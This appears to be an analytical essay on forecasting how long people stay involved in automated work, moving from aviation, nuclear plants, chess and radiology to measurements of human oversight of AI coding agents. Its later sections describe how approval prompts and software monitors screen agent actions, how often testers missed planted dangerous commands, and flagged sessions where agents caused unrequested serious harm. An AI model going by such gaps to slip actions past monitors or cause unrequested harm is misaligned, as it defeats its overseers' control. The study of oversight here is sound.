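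The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation. Constantly watching a display does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to it for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

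People usually have to intervene in an automatic system when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary control. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Many of the people monitoring plants in the early 1980s had the temporary advantage of having once run them by hand.

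The loss of Air France 447, which *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes, fits this account closely. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot stopped working. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up when it should have gone down. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Both junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering.

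Some specialists overgeneralise when they conclude that automation does not save staff. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) classifies the belief that automation reduces manpower as a myth, because operators take on extra tasks such as monitoring. But telephone exchanges lost nearly half their operators when they switched to dialling, and Bradshaw and colleagues accept that minimising human involvement can make sense for some factory jobs.

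Bainbridge's argument does not always favour keeping a person in the loop. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. According to Elish, Google's engineers decided they could not reliably hand control back to a driver in difficult situations, so they stopped designing a car that would need to. The difficulty of rare interventions can therefore be a reason to train people more, as with pilots, or to remove them, as Google did with the driver.

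Forecasters can also give exceptions too much weight. In a 2017 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, William Bonvillian described a talk by John Leonard, an MIT roboticist working on Toyota's driverless cars. On the school run each morning, Leonard had to turn left across fast traffic into a lane of stationary cars. He did it by making eye contact with a sympathetic-looking driver. He said he could not write the algorithm for this and called it "at least a 10-year problem".

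Less than ten years later, Waymo was carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week. The turn in Leonard's example was a real difficulty, and Waymo's cars may still handle it worse than he does. It did not prevent a driverless service, since a robotaxi can wait for a gap or take another route.

In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, the economist Ben Jones makes the broader claim that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can clear. Even if that is true of a whole economy, any particular job can still disappear. Lift operators, for example, lost theirs because passengers could press the buttons themselves.

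Experiments support parts of Bainbridge's argument, especially the limits of attention, and show that people perform rare interventions badly. But the evidence that forecasters forget about such interventions is historical, not experimental.

### Leaving out blame, trust and law

A machine may be able to do a job before anyone is willing or legally able to let it, so a forecaster who considers only its ability will tend to predict too early a date for people to leave. Bainbridge thought people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept dangerous ones that ran without people. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Norwegian law likewise required people on the bridge of the *Yara Birkeland*.

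Elish describes how the operator nearest a machine can also be blamed for a failure they only partly controlled, while the technology keeps its good reputation. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She writes that it can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators turned off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error. But a valve had jammed open, letting cooling water escape, and the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in a key tank. The operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

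Elish found a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who was seen on video looking down before the collision. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off while Uber's software controlled the car.

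Elish's cases show who was blamed after an accident, but they don't show that companies employed the operators in order to have somebody to blame. Three Mile Island needed people to run it, and Uber was testing software that could not yet drive safely. Records showing that a company considered liability when deciding on staff would be much stronger evidence. If companies do keep people near machines to take the blame, those people might remain long after they stop being useful.

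Elish also gives a case in which the operator did not take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could tell that it had malfunctioned only from patients' reports of pain. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Waymo also fits the blame theory poorly, because it removed the employees from its driving seats even though they would have been convenient to blame.

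Considering trust does not guarantee a better forecast. Mindell expected that people would be reluctant to hand driving over to a large company and that this would hold back driverless cars, but Waymo's passengers have mostly not shared that reluctance.

### Forecasting in one's own interest

Self-interest can bias a forecast in either direction, depending on who makes it. Companies that sell automatic machines benefit if customers and investors believe that people will soon be unnecessary. Those whose jobs or programmes depend on people staying have the opposite interest. For example, officers in the MOL programme produced the 1966 study of what a crew could do for MOL.

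This error has the best experimental support, although the experiments concerned lawsuits. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a road accident and a $100,000 claim. They randomly assigned each student the role of plaintiff or defendant, then offered a reward for closely predicting how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded.

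In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher on average than defendants did. The two sides had the same information and the same reason to be accurate, so their assigned roles must have caused most of the difference. In the other 23 pairs, Babcock and colleagues warned the students that people overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to write those weaknesses down. The gap in these pairs was only $4,676. Earlier research had found that a warning alone made no difference, so writing down the weaknesses probably caused most of the reduction.

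Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. They report it not only among students playing a role but also in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Executives making public forecasts usually have more at stake than those students and get no reward for being accurate. They may also say things they don't believe, which the experiment did not test. Still, a self-interested forecast can be right. Brin had good reason to promote Google's cars in 2012, and his prediction that ordinary people would soon ride in them largely came true.

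### Can the list predict anything?

Together, these six errors can explain both why people stayed longer than expected and why they left sooner. Because the list fits either outcome, it can't predict which will happen, which weakens it as an explanation for old forecasts. If each error had an independent 50% chance of appearing in a forecast, 63 of every 64 forecasts would contain at least one, including accurate ones. Finding an error in a failed forecast is therefore weak evidence that the error caused the failure, unless the same error is rarer in accurate forecasts.

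Someone can test this list of errors by identifying the error from a forecast's wording, before knowing the outcome, and predicting in which direction the forecast will be wrong.

| What the forecast does | Expected result | Evidence for the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores progress in a technology that could do people's work | People leave sooner than forecast | Historical cases |
| Ignores progress in a technology that makes people more useful | People stay longer | Historical cases |
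| Doubts the machine and omits remote control | Fewer people at the machine | Historical cases; experiments on a similar mistake |
| Trusts the machine and omits remote control | More people working at a distance | Historical cases; experiments on a similar mistake |
| Assumes a fixed march to autonomy | People stay longer | Historical cases and expert judgement |
| Considers only routine work | People stay longer | Historical cases; experiments show only that rare interventions are hard |
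| Omits blame, trust and law | People stay longer | Historical cases |
| Serves the forecaster's interest | The result suits the forecaster less than predicted | Experiments and a field study, all on disputes |

The errors listed in the table are untested hypotheses. A study measuring bias in old forecasts could test them if its coders also marked these errors. The list would fail the test if the forecasts missed in the expected directions no more often than by chance.

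Even if each row of the table were correct, a forecast might contain two errors that push in opposite directions. Readers could not use the table to predict which error would matter more, because that depends on the size of each.

### Comparing a person on site with one at a distance

A simple cost comparison can show how much each consideration matters. It is an illustration, not a formula that anyone has fitted to past cases. A person stays on site if

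n × L + V > C.

Here n is the number of failures a year that someone on site would prevent but someone working remotely would not, and L is the average loss from each. V is the yearly legal and social value of having a person on site, such as cheaper insurance or more willing passengers. C is the extra yearly cost of having people work on site instead of remotely.

Imagine an automatic harbour ferry. A crew would cost $900,000 a year and a team on shore $400,000, so C is $500,000. The crew would avert ten failures a year and the shore team six, so n is 4. Each failure would cost $100,000, and the crew's presence is worth another $150,000 a year. The left side is $550,000, which is more than C, so the crew stays.

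If better cameras let the shore team prevent seven failures instead of six, the crew's advantage falls to three failures and the left side falls to $450,000. Moving the work ashore is now cheaper, even though the ferry's software needs help just as often as before. Removing everyone would still be a mistake, because the shore team costs $400,000 and prevents $700,000 in losses.

In the same example, a forecaster who forgot about the shore team would compare the crew with nobody at all. The crew would then seem to provide $1,150,000 of benefits for $900,000, and the new cameras would not change this. Someone who ignored trust and law would set V to zero and predict that the crew would leave before the cameras arrived. A forecaster with a stake in the outcome would need to adjust the figures only slightly, because the answer changes when the crew's advantage passes 3.5 failures a year.

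Bainbridge's argument makes n harder to estimate. If lack of practice meant the crew averted nine failures instead of ten, the advantage would again fall to three and the work would move ashore. A shore team looking after several ferries would handle more failures and might stay in better practice.

The owner's comparison may also differ from the public's. If an accident mainly harms other people, the owner may count only part of the loss. If a crew would take the blame, the owner might include that in V even though it makes nobody safer. A law that requires a crew overrides the comparison, so changing the law could remove the crew from a ferry even if its software and costs stayed the same.

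## Which past cases most resemble AI agents?

Unlike the imaginary harbour ferry, a software agent has no crew to bring ashore, so a forecaster only has to predict how often people will intervene remotely. In earlier cases, six features affected how long people stayed, and agents differ from vehicles on all six. The effects in the table are inferred from those cases, not measured.

| Feature of agents | Compared with vehicles | Likely effect on human involvement |
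|---|---|---|
| No body to transport | Owners need not replace trains, cabs or platforms | Shortens it |
| Almost free remote access | A person can answer a question from any computer, without a tether or satellite link | Lengthens it |
| Work faster than a person can read | A robotaxi takes about as long over a journey as a taxi does | Shortens it |
| Easy copying | An improvement reaches every copy at once, but so does a fault | Shortens it for each task, but lengthens it for watching the whole group |
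| Actions that may be reversible | Someone can restore an old draft but may not recover a payment | Shortens it if mistakes can be undone, otherwise lengthens it |
| Uneven regulation | Airliners need official approval, while much office software does not | Shortens it in unregulated work, but lengthens it where a licensed person must sign |

AI agents have no body, which removes one cause of delay. Paris had to change the trains and platforms on Line 1 before it could run the line without drivers, whereas a company can give an agent a new task by changing its instructions. The company may still have to reorganise its records and responsibilities, as AT&T did for automatic switching. But it also gains less from removing people. Leaving the crew off *Reach Remote 1* saved the cost of their quarters, while removing an agent's reviewer saves only wages and waiting time.

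Copying makes it easy to have one agent check another. But copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a second agent gives less protection than it seems to, just as a second pilot does if both pilots eat the same bad food.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours. An agent learns to do 95% of it 100 times faster, and the person still does the other 5%. If h is the person's share and s is the agent's speed relative to a person's, the new time as a fraction of the old is

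h + (1 − h)/s = 0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595.

The whole job is therefore about 17 times faster, not 100 times. It takes 2 hours 23 minutes. The agent works for 23 minutes and the person works for two hours, which is 84% of the total. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

Making the agent ten times faster again would save only about 20 minutes. If the agent could do the person's share at its usual speed, removing the person would save almost two hours and cut the job to 24 minutes. As the agent gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, even without working any slower. The delay is longer if the agent's question arrives at night and waits until morning.

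The company could have agents start other jobs while they wait, but the person's time would still limit output to one job every two hours. The fan-out formula for robotaxis, n ≤ N/I + 1, gives the same result. An agent working at human speed would run for 38 hours for every two hours of attention, so one person could look after 20 agents. At 100 times that speed, it would run for only 23 minutes, and one person could look after 1.2 agents.

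A company can gain most of the speed without removing the person completely. If someone handled only the riskiest tenth of the original 5%, the job would be about 67 times faster than before.

Expensive errors are a reason to keep the person. Suppose the two hours cost $200, and one job in 100 contains an error that only the person would catch. If the error costs $5,000, checking saves an average of $50 a job, which is less than it costs. If the error costs $50,000, checking saves $500 a job and is worth it, unless the delay costs more than $300. Errors would also happen more often without the person, because the agent would work faster. It could finish 20 jobs in an eight-hour day and would make a $50,000 mistake about every five days, compared with about every two years at the old pace of one job a week.

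### Chess teams

Chess has most of the features that should shorten human involvement. The work is entirely digital, programs are fast and easy to copy, and a bad move loses a game at worst. Yet people remained useful for years after a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier (Kasparov, 2010, *The Chess Master and the Computer*). In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Human-computer teams dominated even the strongest computers, and the winners were two American amateurs using three computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the computer could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

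In an interview excerpted by Farnam Street, the economist Tyler Cowen said a practised human with a computer would mostly beat a computer alone at chess, and called this a good metaphor for much of the future job market. By November 2013 he was less confident. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reports that some players thought people no longer improved the computer's play in ninety-minute games, though they still did when each move could take a day. In games of a minute or less, people had stopped helping some time before.

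The teams' advantage was modest even in their best years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by teams between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by computers. Teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves of a later, stronger program, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors.

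Human-computer teams were still ahead of programs playing alone in a 2014 chess tournament that gave each side 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the teams led by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws, according to Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. If the two were equally strong, a split of wins at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. The teams had White, which moves first, more often than the programs did, but correcting for that lowers the teams' score only from 56% to about 54%. A private program running on powerful hardware scored 50% against the teams.

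Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought the teams gained from choosing openings well and comparing programs that disagreed. But they lost time operating the computers and sometimes entered the wrong move. One player missed a win because he trusted several programs that rated the position as a draw.

By 2017 the teams had lost their lead at this speed. After 20 rounds of a similar tournament, a program called Zor had 11.5 points and the best teams had 11. These figures come from a participant, Ozymandias, in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. He had corrected results that he blamed on disconnections and blunders, mostly mouse slips. This probably made the teams look stronger than they were, since such slips are one of the drawbacks of having a person involved.

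People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them through an opponent's clerical error. In another game, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance one pawn, a plan he thought was beyond the computers of the time. The game was still drawn.

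The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws in 136 games. The other ten games were won only because a player had died, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at about 98%.

These draws are weaker evidence than they seem because both sides had a person as well as a computer. They show that one person can hardly gain an advantage over another when both have computers, but not that a team could never beat a program playing alone. A recent match between a team and a program on equal hardware would be a better test. The available results suggest that teams lost their lead at tournament speeds between 2014 and 2017, and that little of it remained in correspondence chess by the early 2020s. People therefore stayed useful for 15 to 25 years after Kasparov's defeat.

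They kept playing. Entries to the correspondence federation's tournaments for earning title qualifications rose from 1,023 in 2023 to 1,086 in 2024. Players take part because they want to, so their participation does not depend on whether they improve the moves.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

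The number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. One recruitment site counted 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026. Hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

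If the country had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training new radiologists after 2016, it would now have roughly 5,000 fewer of them. It had 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022 and was offering at least 1,100 training places a year, judging by figures in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Training takes five or six years, so four or five years of graduates would now be missing.

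His capability forecast was partly right. AI models have beaten radiologists on benchmark tests since 2017, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises a 2025 essay from *Works in Progress* magazine. But the models could lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy in a different hospital, and only 48% of radiologists used AI. Much of the continued demand for radiologists therefore comes from a period when software had not taken over reading scans, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if software did.

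Radiologists spend only 36% of their time reading images and the rest talking to patients, teaching and doing administrative work. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when a machine takes over one task, doctors spend more time on their others. That may not save every job. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 64% as many radiologists for the same number of scans, and scans would have to rise by 56% to keep everyone employed. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made imaging cheaper and faster, but also because the population was ageing and more people had insurance.

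Payment rules are a more direct obstacle to removing radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software working alone missed a disease.

Software for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are false, Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Hospitals are still buying AI to handle more scans because they are short of radiologists, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). While hospitals have more scans than their staff can read, better software may clear the backlog before anyone loses a job to it.

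### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

Trials of diagnosis can test whether a doctor improves an AI system's answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 92% on its own. Physicians with access to it had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was two percentage points, which could easily have been chance (95% interval from −4 to 8).

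The physicians with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports was also not significant. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. Doctors might also have given the chatbot too little information, but *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and found that doctors who pasted in the entire case scored no better than those who typed short queries.

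Two other trials found that AI helped doctors. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians making treatment decisions with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on the disagreements. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. This was not a statistically significant lead over clinicians working with the AI, but there was no sign that the clinicians improved on it.

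All three trials used written cases, so somebody had already questioned the patient and decided which facts mattered. The results are good evidence about whether a doctor should revise the software's diagnosis, but not about whether a clinic could do without the doctor.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Those experiments supplied only 171 of the 1,955 results, and the results varied widely.

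An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found that the relative ability of the human and the AI mattered most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI combinations did 0.46 standard deviations better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human, and 0.54 worse when it was the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one task in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.

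### When does a person add value?

A reviewer can correct the machine's wrong answers but can also spoil its right ones. If the machine is right with probability a, and the reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors and spoils a fraction m of its correct answers, the reviewer improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × m.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of a machine's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. If the machine is right 80% of the time, the reviewer fixes six answers in every 100 and spoils four, which raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. If the machine improves to 90%, a reviewer working at the same rates fixes three and spoils 4.5, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%.

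Reviewers may also get worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions they believed came from an AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people may become less vigilant after seeing many accurate results.

People are more likely to help if they have knowledge the machine lacks or do a different part of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the task, but did not establish that the division was the cause. In early chess teams, people chose openings and decided which program to trust, while the computers did the calculating. Time also matters, because a correspondence player can investigate a doubtful move for days but a blitz player cannot.

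Whether a reviewer is worth having depends on how much harm each error does, as well as on accuracy. With the 90% machine, the reviewer is still worth having, before counting wages and delay, if each error they correct would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as each correct answer they spoil. A doctor who occasionally rejects a correct diagnosis may therefore be worth keeping to catch a missed cancer.

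An agent that reformats backed-up files in an unregulated office is much like a chess program, since a person who checks every step adds delay and may introduce mistakes. An agent that interprets medical scans is closer to the radiology case, where errors can be irreversible and the rules require a doctor. The same agent might do both kinds of work, so a forecast of human involvement has to specify the task as well as the agent.

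## Where are people in the work of AI agents now?

The person responsible for an AI agent may be watching at a keyboard, sitting in a meeting while the agent works, or reading the result the next morning. Most measurements of what these people do come from AI companies, which benefit if customers believe agents need little help. They also mostly concern programming, where a person can often check the result by running the code.

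### How often do people step in?

The most detailed figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. For a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

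The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, which Anthropic cited as evidence that users were holding its models back. It also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By June 2026, METR's figure for a newer model was at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But METR's figures describe how long a person would need. An agent that finishes a five-hour task in 20 minutes has a short turn even if nobody helps it, so the gap between the two measures exaggerates how much users hold agents back.

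Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These two trends are compatible, because someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. Suppose a turn contains 20 actions. A user who approves each one gives 20 inputs, while a user who approves none and interrupts 9% of turns gives an average of 0.09 per turn. The second user interrupts more but gives less than a hundredth of the input, and has moved from being in the loop to being on it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which could explain some of the extra interruptions.

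Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical information. Much of the users' work therefore resembled the remote assistance that Waymo's agents give to cars, except that the users had also set the task.

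In a June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Agents that businesses build themselves

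Many businesses connect their own software to Claude, and Anthropic can see much less of how they use it. In a February study, Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built this way and had a Claude model judge each one. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

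The 73% figure is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the data, because the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic could not see whether anyone checked the finished work. The sample also favours busy agents, since one that takes 1,000 actions counts 1,000 times as much as one that takes a single action.

eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, which covers data from 2025, says that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. An interaction counts as automated if someone hands over a whole task instead of working through it with Claude, so it can be automated even if a person starts it and checks the result. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that collaborative use still made up just over half of ordinary chats.

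Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that three academic groups, including teams at Stanford and Oxford, studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks. This contradicts the idea that people give AI only trivial work and keep the important decisions for themselves, but it does not show how carefully they checked the results.

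### What is an approval worth?

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

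That rate alone does not prove carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they evidently considered some requests more closely than others.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers used the agent in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline fits Bainbridge's warning that people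 are poor at watching for rare events.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. The software blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two would have stopped 943, barely more than the software alone, even though a person would have been asked to approve every command.

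The experiment probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands, because the testers had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic was also promoting auto mode, and it did not report how often the software blocked harmless commands in this test, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that programmers working on their own code could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

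Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Who could stop a mistake?

A person who is present can stop a dangerous action only if they see it, recognise the danger and can still intervene. If s is the share of dangerous actions a person sees in time, r the share of those they recognise, and i the share of those they then manage to stop, people stop a total of

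s × r × i.

In mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. If dangerous commands were equally common in every session, and users in the other 75% saw every command and stopped dangerous ones at the testers' rate of 13.6%, users would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136). The true share could be lower, because many users had also set rules that let common commands run without a permission request. A count of sessions with a user present would include every interactive session.

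On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans. In this mode, a person has to approve actions only in some circumstances, such as after the software has blocked three in a row. The February approval figures therefore reflect a setup that is no longer standard. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

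Some customers had already moved people to the end of the process. At Adobe, engineers responsible for pricing pages review changes that agents have finished. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and their work is ready for review by morning. These reviewers can keep a bad change from going into use, but they are too late to stop an agent from, for example, sending data to the wrong place at 3 a.m.

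### Anthropic's code and research

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) takes the 90% figure from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. It also reports that engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing every line.

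The 90% is a share of the code, not of the work. If people wrote the other 10%, each engineer was still writing up to 4.5 times as much code as in 2024. That seems unlikely, which suggests the amount of code is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic has called lines of code a poor proxy for output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the constraint. Reviewing 45 times as much code at the old pace would take 45 times as long, so engineers must be reviewing each line faster, leaving some of the review to software, or both. The published figures do not show how much code a person reads before it goes into use.

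Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. The share had been 1% in March, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). On the scale Anthropic used, which the nonprofit research group Epoch AI developed, leading ranks above collaborating with people but below working fully autonomously. Anthropic put none of the work it measured in the fully autonomous category. AI also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, which must include some of the work Claude led because the two shares add up to more than 100%.

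People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and such ratings can be wrong in either direction. In the February study, Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, which would make an agent look less independent than it was. Anthropic also has conflicting interests, since a high figure advertises its product but may worry regulators.

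Choosing what to do next is one of a researcher's main jobs, and Claude is getting better at it. The Next Web reports that in an internal Anthropic test, Claude's choice matched or beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the result does not show that Claude chooses better in general.

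METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could have provided a better check. METR had extensive access and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. Even the people who saw the evidence were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

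OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of work. The company said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Researchers often ran several agent sessions at once. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. These decisions are infrequent but carry more authority than approving a command.

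### Thirty thousand agents at once

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August 2026, according to Soni. The company screened every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion screening decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions.

A billion decisions a month is about 370 a second. At five seconds each, people would need about 8,700 full-time workers to make them all, so software must make nearly all of them. Examining the remaining 21,000 or so blocked actions for five minutes each would occupy only 11 people. Anthropic could have a person examine every blocked action, but the figures do not show whether it does.

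The low blocking rate does not measure how many dangerous actions got through. If the screening caught 89% of dangerous actions, as auto mode did in the test, and every block was correct, about 2,600 would have gone ahead that month. This is only an illustration, because some blocks were probably mistaken and the test used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

### Completing a project and running a business

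*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures what agents can produce without help. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, floor plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's written brief and any files the freelancer used, then submits finished work.

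Three people independently compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. Each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues chose an overall judgement because work such as a design can meet every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time, though Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

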